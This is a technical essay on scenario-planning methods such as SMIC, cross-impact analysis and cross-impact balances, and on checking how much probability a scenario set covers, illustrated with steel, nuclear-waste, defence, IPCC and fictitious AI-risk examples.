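Experts rate each hypothesis on a coarse scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). For conditional probabilities, they can also answer 6 if the other hypothesis makes no difference. The handbook does not list the percentages behind the five ratings. If they ran evenly from 10% to 90%, each step would be 20 percentage points, so the third decimal of the steel figures would mean little.

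An expert's answers usually contradict each other. Duperrin and Godet give the example of an ecological catastrophe, C, and a draconian environmental law, L. An expert may think that a catastrophe would make the law more likely, and that the law would make a catastrophe less likely. Both beliefs are reasonable if the expert imagines a different event coming first in each case. But SMIC doesn't account for the order of events, and without it the two answers are incompatible. If P(L given C) is greater than P(L), then P(C and L) is greater than P(C)P(L), so P(C given L) is greater than P(C). A survey asking AI experts about a disaster and a treaty could run into the same problem.

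SMIC deals with contradictions by looking for the joint distribution that comes closest to an expert's answers. Write P for the probabilities the expert gave and p for those the program has to find. For two hypotheses i and j, the product P(i given j)P(j) is the expert's estimate of the probability that both are true. Similarly, P(i given not j)P(not j) is an estimate of the probability that i is true and j is false. The program minimises the total squared difference between these estimates and its own probabilities:

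Σ [P(i given j)P(j) − p(i and j)]² + Σ [P(i given not j)P(not j) − p(i and not j)]²

Both sums run over all ordered pairs of different hypotheses. The solution must meet two constraints:

p(s) ≥ 0 for every combination s, and Σ p(s) = 1

Each p(i and j) is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which both i and j occur. In the steel study, p(W and E) = p(111) + p(110). The method minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints, which makes it a quadratic programme. The result is always coherent because the method calculates every other probability from those of the combinations.

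Suppose an expert gives E a probability of 70%, and W a probability of 50% if E is true. These answers imply a 35% probability that both are true. The same expert gives W a probability of 60%, and E a probability of 80% if W is true, which implies 48%. If no other answers mattered, the program's estimate would be the midpoint, 41.5%, which minimizes the sum of the two squared differences.

The corrections can be large. Duperrin and Godet tried the method on three events that might happen by 1990: river water warming to more than 30°C, nuclear power supplying 75% of electricity, and 200,000 people marching against nuclear plants. The correction lowered the experts' probability of a march, if the rivers warmed, from 90% to 59%. In a second trial, the experts first discussed how the events might cause each other and then thought at length about each number. The program changed their three marginal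 probabilities by no more than four percentage points, but it raised the probability that nuclear power would reach the 75% share, given a march, from 30% to 65%. Every figure published from the steel study was corrected this way, whether or not such corrections are legitimate.

Several joint distributions can fit the same answers about single hypotheses and pairs equally well, so SMIC needs another rule to choose one. In the 1974 version, experts also estimated the probability that none of the events would happen. In the first trial they put it at 10%, and the most likely combination was a march and the 75% nuclear share without warm rivers, at 19.8%. When Duperrin and Godet changed the 10% to 5% and left the probabilities of single events and pairs the same, this combination fell to fourth, at 15.0%, and the nuclear share alone became the most likely, at 22.2%.

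The consultancy SEMA, which developed the method further, used a different rule. SEMA's *Prospective et aide à la décision* (2009), a brochure about its work in the 1970s, recommends the distribution that gives the most probable combination the highest possible probability, on the assumption that most experts answer with one future in mind and consider it clearly more likely than the rest. Under this rule, an expert who is undecided between several futures will appear more decided than they are.

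Finally, the analysts average the experts' probabilities for each combination and rank the combinations by that average. Godet and colleagues advise choosing three or four scenarios from the top of the ranking, including at least one with a high average probability and others that contrast with it.

### Where the 60% came from

The handbook does not explain why the steel group missed so much, but the eight probabilities it publishes are enough to work out the reason. The calculations below do not appear in the handbook.

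The experts' marginal probabilities were 56.1% for weak growth, 74.8% for strong environmental pressure and 58.0% for strong competition. The scenario set contains every combination without strong environmental pressure, but only one with it, 010. The set therefore covers all of the probability the experts assigned to futures without strong environmental pressure, but only 20% (0.147/0.748) of the probability they assigned to futures with it, which they thought three times as likely.

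If the probabilities of two developments add up to more than 100%, the two must sometimes occur together. Weak growth and strong environmental pressure add up to 130.9%, so the probability that both occur is at least 30.9%. For environmental pressure and competition, the minimum is 32.8%. The group had excluded both pairs, so its scenarios could cover at most about 67% of the probability, even if the experts had judged these developments to be as incompatible as possible. The three marginal probabilities alone would have shown that the set failed this handbook's rule of thumb of 70% to 80%.

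This check takes little effort because it needs only one probability for each hypothesis, but it is useful only when those probabilities are high. In the fictitious AI example, a sharp speed-up has a probability of 50% and unintended goals have a probability of 40%. These add up to less than 100%, so the two might never occur together, and the planners would have to ask how one affects the other.

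In the steel study, the answers about how the hypotheses affect each other lowered coverage from the maximum of 67% to 40%. That is almost exactly what the marginals would give if the three hypotheses were independent:

| Combination | From the experts' answers | If W, E and R were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.237 | 0.243 |
| 110 | 0.200 | 0.176 |
| 011 | 0.164 | 0.190 |
| Total excluded | 0.601 | 0.610 |

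So the experts mostly saw little connection between developments that the planners thought were in conflict. Their answers did not support the planners' first argument, since they thought strong environmental pressure was slightly more likely with weak growth (78%) than without it (71%). They gave the second argument some support, putting the probability of strong competition at 54% with strong environmental pressure and 71% without it. The planners were right about the direction of this effect, but strong competition was still more likely than not under strong environmental pressure, which made it a poor candidate for exclusion.

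If all eight combinations had been equally likely, any five would have covered 62.5%. This is also the average coverage of the 56 possible sets of five, whatever the probabilities. On the published figures, the group's choice has the lowest coverage of all 56, because it left out the three most likely combinations. The exact ranking may depend on how the program chose between distributions that fitted the answers equally well, but the 67% maximum does not, because all of those distributions have the same marginals.

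The planners may have thought strong environmental pressure much less likely than the experts did. If the experts had kept their other views about growth and competition, their probability of strong environmental pressure would have had to fall to 37%, half the figure they gave, for coverage to reach 70%. The handbook does not record what probability the planners would have given, so we cannot tell how much they disagreed with the experts about environmental pressure itself and how much about what would accompany it.

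### What the published account leaves out

Godet and colleagues do not state how many experts took part in the steel study, who they were, or whether any of them belonged to the planning group. They also do not give the original answers or show how much the experts differed. The average of 23.7% for scenario 111 could mean that every expert gave it about 24%, or that half gave it nearly 50% and the others almost nothing.

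This makes it hard to decide whom to believe. The calculation compares the planners' opinion with the experts', and the planners had spent months on the subject. The handbook's general argument for consulting experts is that an opinion typical of a group of actors is worth having even if it is wrong, because those actors will base their decisions on it. That is a good reason to ask regulators about environmental pressure or carmakers about rival materials, but a weaker reason to ask a steel panel about GDP, over which its members have little influence.

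The handbook came out in 2000, five years before its figures could be compared with what happened. A later comparison would still have been difficult because, although weak growth has a numerical threshold, the handbook does not define strong environmental pressure or strong competition. Two people could therefore classify France in 2005 differently.

Even an undisputed outcome would have been only moderately informative. Suppose the planners had believed that their set held 90% of the probability. If one of the excluded combinations had then come true, the experts' figures would have given that outcome six times the probability that the planners' did (60% against 10%). If a covered combination had come true instead, the planners' figures would have given that outcome a little over twice the probability that the experts' did (90% against 40%). Godet and colleagues similarly compare such probabilities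 to a gambler's bets, which one can judge only after a series of them.

The heading of their account describes the consequences of the calculation as surprising, and they presumably chose this case for that reason. So although the steel study is good evidence that such a test can expose wrongly excluded combinations, it is poor evidence of how often planners make mistakes this large.

### Can a few scenarios cover 70%?

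Godet and colleagues want at least a 70% or 80% chance that the future will match one of the chosen scenarios. They do not derive this threshold. It is easy to meet with three hypotheses. In the steel study, the four most likely combinations account for 75% of the probability and the six most likely for 93%, so the group could have met it without writing any more scenarios.

The threshold becomes harder to meet as the number of hypotheses grows. According to the handbook, about a third of the possible combinations, such as 10 out of 32, are usually enough to cover 80% of the probability. When uncertainty is high, it takes more than half, as in the steel study, which needs five of its eight combinations to pass 80%. Yet the handbook also recommends choosing only three or four scenarios. With five or six hypotheses, that few scenarios can usually cover 80% only if each one represents several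 similar combinations.

SEMA took this approach in a study of offshore oil that looked ahead from 1975 to 1990. Its six hypotheses included continued American leadership, solidarity among the oil-exporting countries of OPEC, and strong growth in offshore activity. SEMA sorted the most probable of the 64 combinations into three broad lines of development, then expanded one combination from each into a full scenario. In the main scenario, which had the highest average probability, all six hypotheses were true.

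Under SEMA's general procedure, analysts were supposed to draw up a shortlist of about ten combinations that left out only a little of each expert's probability before they chose the final scenarios. This is stricter than requiring high average coverage, since a set can do well on average and still omit most of what one expert considers likely. But SEMA did not publish the coverage of the shortlist, the three lines or the three scenarios, so we can't tell from the offshore study whether the steel result was unusual.

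The study does reveal a problem with using SMIC for a coverage test. For each expert, only about 15 of the 64 combinations had a probability above zero. Most of the other 49 got zero because of the mathematics, not because the expert had ruled them out. SEMA applied its rule for choosing a distribution with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. The algorithm's solutions have no more positive probabilities than there are independent conditions to satisfy. Here there are at most 22: six for the single hypotheses, 15 for the pairs, and one because the total must be 1. At least 42 combinations therefore get a probability of exactly zero, whatever the expert thinks of them. Averaging over many experts hides some of these zeros but does not correct the underlying estimates. A planner who treated the zeros as expert judgments could exclude a combination that no expert had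 dismissed.

A group working on AI may have more hypotheses than either of these studies. The Centre for Future Generations had nine. Suppose experts were 80% sure of the answer to each, and the hypotheses were independent. The most likely combination of answers would have a probability of 0.8⁹, or 13%. The five most likely would together cover 27%, and it would take 42 of the 512 combinations to reach 70%. Strong links between the hypotheses could reduce that number, but a handful of scenarios that each specify an answer for all nine will usually fail the test.

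Such a group could decide which hypotheses affect its plans and leave the others unspecified in its scenarios. If only three of the nine affected them, three scenarios would cover 77%. The group would then have to check that its plans for each scenario still worked however the other six turned out.

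## Computing the range of coverage from pairwise judgements

Cross-impact methods, which include SMIC, began with a card game. In the mid-1960s, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed *Future* for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes the rules. Each card named a future event and gave its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the probabilities of other events. Once they had rolled for every event, the events that had happened made up a scenario.

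In 1968, Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, wrote a computer program that played in almost the same way. It took the events in random order, decided by chance whether each one happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the others. It repeated this from the start many times. The share of plays in which an event happened became that event's new probability.

This works for single events but poorly for rare combinations. Roponen and Salo point out that an improbable combination turns up in only a small fraction of the plays, even though its consequences could be severe. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that it will not appear at all in 10,000 plays, and it takes about a million plays to estimate that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value. A modern computer can run that many plays, but they would not solve a second problem. The cards describe only how one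 event affects another, so the program needs its own rule for how two events that have both occurred affect a third.

Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, gave lower and upper bounds on the probability that several events all happen, or all fail to happen, which could replace the random plays used in simulation. They concluded that cross-impact analysis had too many problems with probability to serve as a quantitative technique in its existing form, but still recommended it for promoting discussion. *Assessing Scenario Probabilities Via Interactive Goal Programming* presents a later method that uses optimisation to calculate scenario probabilities from judgements about single events and pairs of events.

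SMIC also uses optimisation, but it produces a single joint distribution. A coverage test can instead consider every distribution that fits the experts' answers and report the lowest and highest coverage across those distributions.

### More unknowns than answers

For N yes-or-no hypotheses, experts can give N marginal probabilities and one more number for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs. For a pair F and M, that number can be the probability that both are true. Combined with P(F) and P(M), it gives by subtraction the probabilities that only F is true, that only M is true, and that neither is. Experts could also give a conditional probability instead of the joint one.

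The joint distribution has 2^N probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves 2^N − 1 to find.

| Hypotheses | Numbers from marginals and pairs | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 21 | 63 |
| 9 | 45 | 511 |
| 18 | 171 | 262,143 |

With three hypotheses, the experts' answers provide all but one of the numbers needed. With nine, as in the Centre for Future Generations' study, they provide less than a tenth of them.

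Asking about pairs is already hard work. Gordon's version requires a conditional probability for each pair in both directions, or 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. He warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Murray Turoff, who devised another variant in 1972, later built an 18-event model of why software projects exceed their budgets or disappoint their users. *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis* (Turoff and Bañuls, 2011) reports that the model required about 196 estimates, all of which Turoff made himself.

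The wording of the questions also matters. Gordon notes that in some studies experts are asked for the probability of each event assuming none of the others has occurred, while in others they are asked to take the rest into account. Only the second wording gives a marginal probability. In the fictitious AI example, the probability that one actor controls the most capable AI (C) is 40%, but if F and M are both false, it is 0.05/0.35, or 14%. Two experts with the same beliefs could therefore answer 40% and 14% because they interpreted the question differently, and the difference would show up in the calculation as a disagreement.

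### The range in the AI example

Suppose the planning group has asked experts only for the marginal probabilities and got P(F) = 0.50, P(M) = 0.40 and P(C) = 0.40. These barely constrain coverage. If M and C always occurred together and never with F, then 100 would have a probability of 0.50, 011 would have 0.40 and 000 would have 0.10. Of these, only 000 is in the scenario set, so coverage would be 10%. If instead M and C always occurred together and only with F, then 111 would have 0.40, 100 would have 0.10 and 000 would have 0.50, and coverage would be 90%.

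Now suppose the experts also answer the three questions about pairs:

P(F and M) = 0.25, P(F and C) = 0.30, P(M and C) = 0.20

The probability that all three hypotheses are true, t, is still missing. Given t, every other probability follows by subtraction. For example, F and M are both true only in 111 and 110, which have a combined probability of 0.25, so 110 has probability 0.25 − t.

| Combination | In the set? | Probability | Possible values |
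|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Yes | t | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 110 | No | 0.25 − t | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 101 | No | 0.30 − t | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 011 | No | 0.20 − t | 0 to 0.10 |
| 100 | No | t − 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 010 | Yes | t − 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 001 | Yes | t − 0.10 | 0 to 0.10 |
| 000 | Yes | 0.45 − t | 0.25 to 0.35 |

No probability can be negative. The entry for 001 therefore requires t to be at least 0.10, and the entry for 011 requires it to be at most 0.20. Adding up the four combinations in the set gives:

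coverage = t + (t − 0.05) + (t − 0.10) + (0.45 − t) = 0.30 + 2t

Coverage is therefore between 50% and 70%. A group that wanted 80% coverage could stop asking questions, because its set falls short for every possible value of t. It could also identify 101 as a combination worth adding. This excluded combination, in which one actor pulls far ahead with systems that do what it wants, has a probability of at least 10% under every joint distribution that fits the answers.

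Catastrophe coverage is much less certain. With the values of q(s) used earlier, it is 28% if t is 0.10 and 71% if t is 0.20. The overall probability of catastrophe hardly changes, falling from 18% to 16%. Experts could therefore estimate the total risk fairly precisely by answering questions about pairs, yet leave open whether the scenarios contain most of it or little more than a quarter.

The same calculation gives a narrower range for the steel study, with coverage between 38% and 45% if the pair probabilities implied by its published figures are right.

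### One more question

In the AI example, a single question about all three hypotheses reduces the range of coverage to one value. The question is how likely it is that one actor controls the most capable AI if progress speeds up sharply and leading systems pursue unintended goals. If the answer is 60%, then t = 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 and coverage is 60%.

The earlier answers restrict this one to between 40% and 80%. Within those limits, each change of 10 percentage points in the answer changes coverage by 5 points, so the experts don't need to be precise. If they said only that the probability was between 50% and 70%, coverage would be between 55% and 65%.

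The experts could also determine P(C given F and M) without giving a new number. Their earlier judgements imply that P(C given F) is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. If they judge that, once progress has sped up sharply, unintended goals do not change the probability that one actor is in control, then P(C given F and M) must also be 60%. This is a judgement of conditional independence, which means that two hypotheses are unrelated once the truth of another is known. Experts may find it easier to explain and defend than a percentage.

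A simulation would have calculated an answer. Gordon's procedure works with odds, which are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it will not. F multiplies the odds of C by 2.25, and M multiplies them by 1.5. If both have occurred before the program determines whether C happens, it applies both multipliers, which raises the probability of C from 40% to 69%. That may be a reasonable guess, but it comes from the program's arithmetic rather than from the experts, who might reject it.

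With more hypotheses, one further question is rarely enough, because the answers about pairs are consistent with a much wider range of probabilities. Suppose that each of six hypotheses has a probability of 50% and that every pair is independent. If all six were fully independent, the probability that they are all true would be 1/64, or 1.6%. But the same 21 answers, six about single hypotheses and 15 about pairs, are also consistent with a probability of 0 or 12.5%.

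Suppose there are six hypotheses, and combinations with the same number of true hypotheses are equally likely. If one, three or five hypotheses are true, with probabilities of 18.75%, 62.5% and 18.75%, all six are never true together. If two, three or six are true, with probabilities of 37.5%, 50% and 12.5%, all six are true together one time in eight. An expert asked only about single hypotheses and pairs would give the same answers in both cases.

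### Linear programmes for larger sets

With more than three hypotheses, nobody can find the range by hand, but a computer can. Salo and colleagues treat the probability of each combination as an unknown and every expert judgement as a constraint on the unknowns. Their program then searches all the joint distributions that satisfy the constraints for the one that makes the total risk as high as possible, and for the one that makes it as low as possible. In the notation used here, it does the following:

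maximise, then minimise, Σ p(s)q(s) over all combinations

subject to p(s) ≥ 0, Σ p(s) = 1, and the experts' judgements

To find the range of coverage, a group would replace the first line with the sum of p(s) over its scenario set and keep the constraints the same.

Experts can give ranges instead of exact figures. If they say that the probability of M given F is at most 60%, the constraint is:

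p(111) + p(110) ≤ 0.6 × [p(111) + p(110) + p(101) + p(100)]

This inequality and the quantity to maximise are both sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so the problem is a linear programme. Standard software can solve one with thousands of unknowns. Catastrophe coverage is a ratio of two sums, so it doesn't fit this form directly. A group can still use the software to test whether catastrophe coverage could fall below, say, 30%, by checking whether the covered risk minus 0.3 times the total risk can be negative.

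Each new judgement either narrows the range or leaves it unchanged. Salo and colleagues therefore recommend working in rounds and comparing the range with the highest risk that the decision-makers would tolerate. The system is safe enough if the upper bound is below that level and unsafe if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the analysts ask the experts for more information. Before asking a question, they can use the program to calculate which answers would be compatible with the earlier ones. Judgements that no joint distribution satisfies need separate treatment.

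The method needs an estimate of the consequences for every combination, including those nobody has written up. Nine yes-or-no hypotheses require 512 values of q(s). Salo and colleagues suggest that if the consequences depend mainly on a few factors, experts could estimate them for pairs or triplets of outcomes instead.

### The nuclear waste example

Salo and colleagues tried the method on a model of a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. The model has nine factors, such as earthquakes, the flow of water and the width of cracks in the barriers. Seven have two possible outcomes and two have three, which makes 1,152 combinations. For each combination, they had an estimate of the probability that people would receive more radiation than a safety threshold allows. They then calculated the highest possible overall probability of exceeding the threshold, in three steps:

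| Information about the factors | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| A range for the probability of each outcome | 0.576 |
| The same, plus ranges for how strongly some linked factors affect each other | 0.571 |
| The same, plus near-independence among six factors | 0.427 |

The information in the second step, such as that a major earthquake makes rapid decay of the barriers 1.6 to 7.0 times as likely, barely changed the result. One reason may be that major earthquakes have a probability of less than 1% in the model, so a constraint on their effects applies to few of the futures that contribute to the total.

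In the third step, Salo and colleagues stated that learning the outcome of one of the six factors changes the probability of any outcome of another factor by at most 0.5% of its value. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so this one statement produced 60 narrow ranges. They attribute the large reduction to the number of these ranges and how narrow they are.

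A group planning for AI catastrophe could also ask which hypotheses are unrelated and how strongly the related ones are connected, but it would need good reasons for its answers. The engineers at Dessel had physical grounds for treating earthquakes and the chemistry of concrete as separate, whereas developments in AI policy and technology tend to affect each other.

The figures for Dessel are only illustrative, and Salo and colleagues stress that they do not indicate whether the repository is safe. They published upper bounds because safety regulators want estimates that do not understate the risk. For a coverage test, the cautious figure is the lower bound, because a group that looked only at the highest coverage its experts' answers allow could be complacent.

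### Asking how many times more likely

Experts in such a study need not give conditional probabilities. Salo and colleagues, and later Roponen and Salo, ask how many times more likely one outcome becomes if another is known to occur. The answer is the cross-impact multiplier:

multiplier for a and b = P(a given b)/P(a) = P(a and b)/[P(a)P(b)]

In the AI example, the multiplier for F and C is 0.30/(0.50 × 0.40) = 1.5, so a sharp speed-up makes it 1.5 times as likely that one actor controls the most capable AI. A multiplier of 1 means the two outcomes are independent, and a value below 1 means each makes the other less likely.

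Swapping a and b in the formula leaves the multiplier unchanged, so experts need to consider each pair only once. The multiplier also does not require one outcome to cause the other. Roponen and Salo give the example of a heat alarm and a smoke alarm, which tend to go off together because a fire sets off both. They cite evidence that people are better at judging relative sizes than at giving numerical values, which suggests that experts may find multipliers easier to estimate than conditional probabilities.

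Multipliers have two drawbacks. When the marginal probabilities are given as ranges, a range for a multiplier adds a constraint in which unknowns are multiplied together. This makes the problem nonlinear and harder to solve, though commercial software solved the Dessel example. Multipliers also have a ceiling that experts may not notice. An outcome with a marginal probability of 50% can become at most twice as likely, because no probability can exceed 100%.

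### Estimating a single distribution

The linear programmes of Salo and colleagues work only if at least one joint distribution satisfies all the judgements. Roponen and Salo wanted a method that would also work when none does and could handle more factors. Their method produces one joint distribution that fits the judgements as closely as possible.

It builds up the combinations one factor at a time:

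1. Take the marginal probabilities of the first factor from the experts.
2. Add the next factor, and find its conditional probabilities given each combination of the factors already included. These must reproduce the new factor's marginal probabilities exactly and come as close as possible to the experts' multipliers, as measured by squared differences.
3. Multiply these conditional probabilities by the probabilities of the existing combinations to get those of the longer combinations.
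4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every factor is included.

If the experts judge that a new factor is unrelated to some of the earlier ones once the others are known, step 2 can ignore the unrelated ones, which greatly reduces the computation. When Roponen and Salo tried to fit all the combinations at once, computers with 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory ran out at tens of thousands of combinations. With the stepwise method, a laptop processed 121 factors with three outcomes each in 0.36 seconds, although the inputs were random numbers and each factor depended directly on at most three others.

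Like SMIC, the method must select one distribution when several fit equally well. Roponen and Salo start their calculation from equal probabilities, which leads to a nearly uniform distribution, and they consider this appropriate when experts have given no further information. The choice can still affect coverage. In the AI example, the distribution closest to uniform that fits the three marginals and three pairs has t = 0.175 and coverage of 65%, which is 5 percentage points more than the experts' answer about all three hypotheses would give.

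Roponen and Salo also describe how to search for other distributions with the same pair probabilities as the fitted one. Analysts could, for example, find the one that gives a particular combination its highest possible probability. A planning group could use the same procedure to find the lowest and highest coverage its scenarios could have. This would work even if the experts' original answers contradicted each other, but the range would then depend on how the method had reconciled those answers.

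### 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces

Roponen and Salo applied their method to a study of how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. After a literature review and interviews, they identified ten factors with three outcomes each. They held a four-hour online workshop with a small panel of experts in military logistics and in the business and technology of 3D printing. The panel split one factor into two, which gave 11 factors and 177,147 possible combinations of outcomes. Seven of the factors described the industry and its regulation, in Finland or worldwide, and four described the armed forces' use of the technology.

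The experts gave a probability for each outcome and then scored how outcomes affected each other on a scale from −3 to 3. They knew that the scores stood for multipliers of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Scoring every pair of factors would have taken 495 judgements, or one every 29 seconds for four hours. They scored only the pairs of factors they thought were informative about each other, and the analysis treated the rest as conditionally independent. A laptop then calculated the joint distribution in 3.9 seconds.

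The results gave a 41% probability that printed spare parts would have low importance both in peacetime and in a crisis. The marginal probabilities alone would have allowed anything from 15% to 45%. The parts had almost no chance of becoming important if the armed forces printed only individual items or had very little access to the digital model files. Roponen and Salo therefore advised the armed forces to start building a library of these files early if they wanted to pursue the technology.

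The study also shows how strongly links between factors can concentrate probability. With the experts' judgements about links included, the most likely combination of the seven outside factors, in which each takes its middle outcome, had a probability of 8.62%. That is about seven times the 1.2% given by multiplying the marginals, which assumes the factors are independent. A pessimistic combination, with slow growth and little technical progress, had a probability of 2.28%, about 20 times what independence would give. Together, these two combinations out of 2,187 hold 11% of the probability. If the factors in an AI study were as closely linked, a small scenario set could cover far more of the probability than a calculation assuming independence would give.

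These figures depend on a rather coarse scale. The lowest positive score stands for a multiplier of 1.5, which would raise any probability above two thirds to more than 100%. The experts gave a 90% probability to legal rules like those for other manufacturing, so nothing could make that outcome even 1.2 times as likely. Each figure is also a single estimate from a range that Roponen and Salo did not report. The 8.62% is probably less certain than the 41%, because it depends on seven factors instead of two.

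Roponen and Salo tested how much information is lost when a joint distribution is described only through pairs of factors. They generated ten random joint distributions for eight factors with three outcomes each, calculated the marginals and multipliers exactly, and tried to recover the original distributions from them. The method reproduced every marginal and multiplier, and changing the order of the factors made little difference. But the recovered distributions differed significantly from the originals, because the marginals and multipliers didn't preserve any information about how three or more factors interact. The test was deliberately hard, since random distributions have no simple structure, and experts' beliefs may be easier to recover. Still, a method can match every answer about pairs, and give nearly the same result whatever the order of the factors, while giving the wrong probabilities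 for combinations of three or more.

Gordon acknowledged that important interactions may involve three or more events, but he expected questions about them to increase the work tremendously. For 11 factors with three outcomes each, there are 4,455 triplets of outcomes. Roponen and Salo also think it impractical to ask about them all, though they note that adding a few individual constraints would be straightforward. A coverage test may need only a few. The group could compare the distribution that gives the lowest coverage with the one that gives the highest, find the triplet whose probability differs most between them, and ask the experts about that one first.

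## Cross-impact balances, which use no probabilities

In 2001 Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher in Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), which uses no probabilities, unlike Roponen and Salo's method and SMIC. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. A combination of states is consistent if every factor is in the state that the other factors, taken together, favour most. Planners then write scenarios for the consistent combinations.

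A computer can check every combination this way, including those the planners never considered. CIB can therefore expose omissions, but it is much less clear what it shows about coverage.

### The consistency condition

Write C_ij(k, l) for the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j, and s_i for the state of factor i in combination s. According to Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, s is consistent if:

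Σ C_ij(s_i, s_j) ≥ Σ C_ij(s_i, l), for every factor j and every state l of that factor

Both sums run over all factors i other than j. The left side is the total support for the state that j is in, and the right side is the total support for an alternative state. A tie counts as a pass.

Suppose the experts in the fictitious AI example give scores that follow their probabilities. If another hypothesis has a 50% probability when one hypothesis is true, the score is 0. Every 15 percentage points above or below 50% adds or subtracts one point, and the result is rounded to the nearest whole number. The table shows the scores when each hypothesis is true. When it is false, the scores have the opposite sign.

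| If this is the case | Score for F | Score for M | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F true | – | 0 | +1 |
| F false | – | −1 | −2 |
| M true | +1 | – | 0 |
| M false | −1 | – | −1 |
| C true | +2 | 0 | – |
| C false | −1 | −1 | – |

In combination 101, one actor pulls far ahead with systems that do what it wants. M being false and C being true give F a total of −1 + 2 = +1, which favours F being true, as it is in 101. The totals for M (0 + 0) and C (1 − 1) are both zero, which favours neither true nor false, so 101 passes. In 010, F and C are both false, which gives M a total of −2. M being false therefore scores +2, but M is true in 010, so the combination falls short by 4 points.

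| Combination | In the set? | Totals for F, M, C | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Yes | +3, 0, +1 | Passes | 0.15 |
| 110 | No | 0, −1, +1 | Short by 2 | 0.10 |
| 101 | No | +1, 0, 0 | Passes | 0.15 |
| 011 | No | +3, −1, −2 | Short by 6 | 0.05 |
| 100 | No | −2, −1, 0 | Short by 4 | 0.10 |
| 010 | Yes | 0, −2, −2 | Short by 4 | 0.10 |
| 001 | Yes | +1, −1, −3 | Short by 6 | 0.05 |
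| 000 | Yes | −2, −2, −3 | Passes | 0.30 |

The check identifies combination 101, which the planning group had left out. The three combinations that pass account for 60% of the probability, as much as the group's four scenarios. But the five that fail account for 46% of the probability of catastrophe, and half of that comes from combination 110, which fails by only 2 points.

These scores are unusually favourable to the method because they reflect how likely each hypothesis is, whereas in CIB experts score whether one state promotes or hinders another. The experts think a sharp speed-up raises the probability of unintended goals from 30% to 50%, so they might well score that influence +1 instead of 0. M's total in 101 would then be +1, and 101 would fail. The experts' probabilities would be unchanged, but only 111 and 000 would pass, and the group already had both.

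CIB does have an advantage over the Centre for Future Generations' method of discarding combinations one pair at a time. It can keep a combination in which two developments work against each other, if other factors outweigh the conflict. CIB can also represent developments that matter only together, even though it adds up the effects of pairs. Weimer-Jehle gives an example in which each of two hypotheses adds 1 to the score of a third if true and subtracts 2 if false, so the total is positive only if both are true. More complicated rules may need auxiliary factors, which somebody would have to think to add.

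### The test on the climate panel's scenarios

The best-known use of CIB to look for omissions examined the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published in 2000. The report contains 40 greenhouse gas emissions scenarios in four families. Its writers decided which developments to combine based on their understanding of how driving forces interact. For example, the IPCC considered it rather inconsistent to pair rapid technological change with low labour productivity and stagnant incomes. It deliberately left out the extremes found in earlier studies and described all its scenarios as "equally sound".

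Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied CIB to this set after the fact. They reconstructed the published storylines' assumptions about how the driving forces affect each other, then used those assumptions to check the storylines. According to the summary in Kosow (2015), *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, the official storylines varied widely in consistency, and the set lacked "several" fully consistent combinations. Schweizer and Kriegler found that carbon-intensive storylines in particular were underrepresented.

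Schweizer had carried out an earlier version of the test for a 2010 dissertation. Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* reports that some very carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent, even though their emissions might exceed any in the official set. They remained consistent when Schweizer changed the individual judgements. But the official scenarios with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions became much more consistent only when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy.

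This is good evidence that CIB can find combinations that experienced scenario writers have missed, including, in this case, some of the most harmful ones. It doesn't show how much probability the official set lacked, because "several" missing combinations could hold 5% of the probability or 50%. Schweizer noted that actual emissions had recently been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered, but a few years of data only weakly support a projection that runs to 2100.

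### The dispute over leaving out probabilities

Salo and colleagues object that the consistency condition is too strict to produce a comprehensive set of scenarios. In an example that Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, which has four factors with three states each and a fifth with four, only three of the 324 combinations meet the condition. Salo and colleagues also construct matrices in which no combination meets it, including one with three factors whose states are ordered from low to high.

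Duperrin and Godet's example of an ecological catastrophe and a draconian environmental law shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe promotes the law and its absence hinders the law, while the law hinders a catastrophe and its absence promotes one. Then all four combinations fail. If there is both a catastrophe and a law, the law hinders the catastrophe. If there is only a law, the absence of a catastrophe favours repeal. If there is neither, the absence of a law promotes a catastrophe. If there is only a catastrophe, it promotes the law.

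Salo and colleagues acknowledge that an empty result can be blamed on inconsistent judgements, but a defender of CIB could say that these judgements are sensible and describe a system that never settles. Weimer-Jehle proves that, for every matrix, repeatedly moving each factor to the state the others favour most leads to either a consistent combination or a cycle. Here the cycle runs through catastrophe, law, safety and repeal. Knowing about the cycle is useful, but a planner would still need a scenario for the stage with the catastrophe.

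A more serious objection is that analysts may discard the inconsistent combinations without estimating their risk. In the 2006 example, a group that kept only the three consistent combinations would drop 321 others. Salo and colleagues concede that this need not lead to complacency about safety if analysts deliberately add dangerous scenarios and allow for those they do not develop. But CIB provides no theory for judging whether they have added enough. For planners who want to avoid probabilities, Salo and colleagues would prefer a method that searches for a diverse set of plausible scenarios, such as one that other researchers used for Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency.

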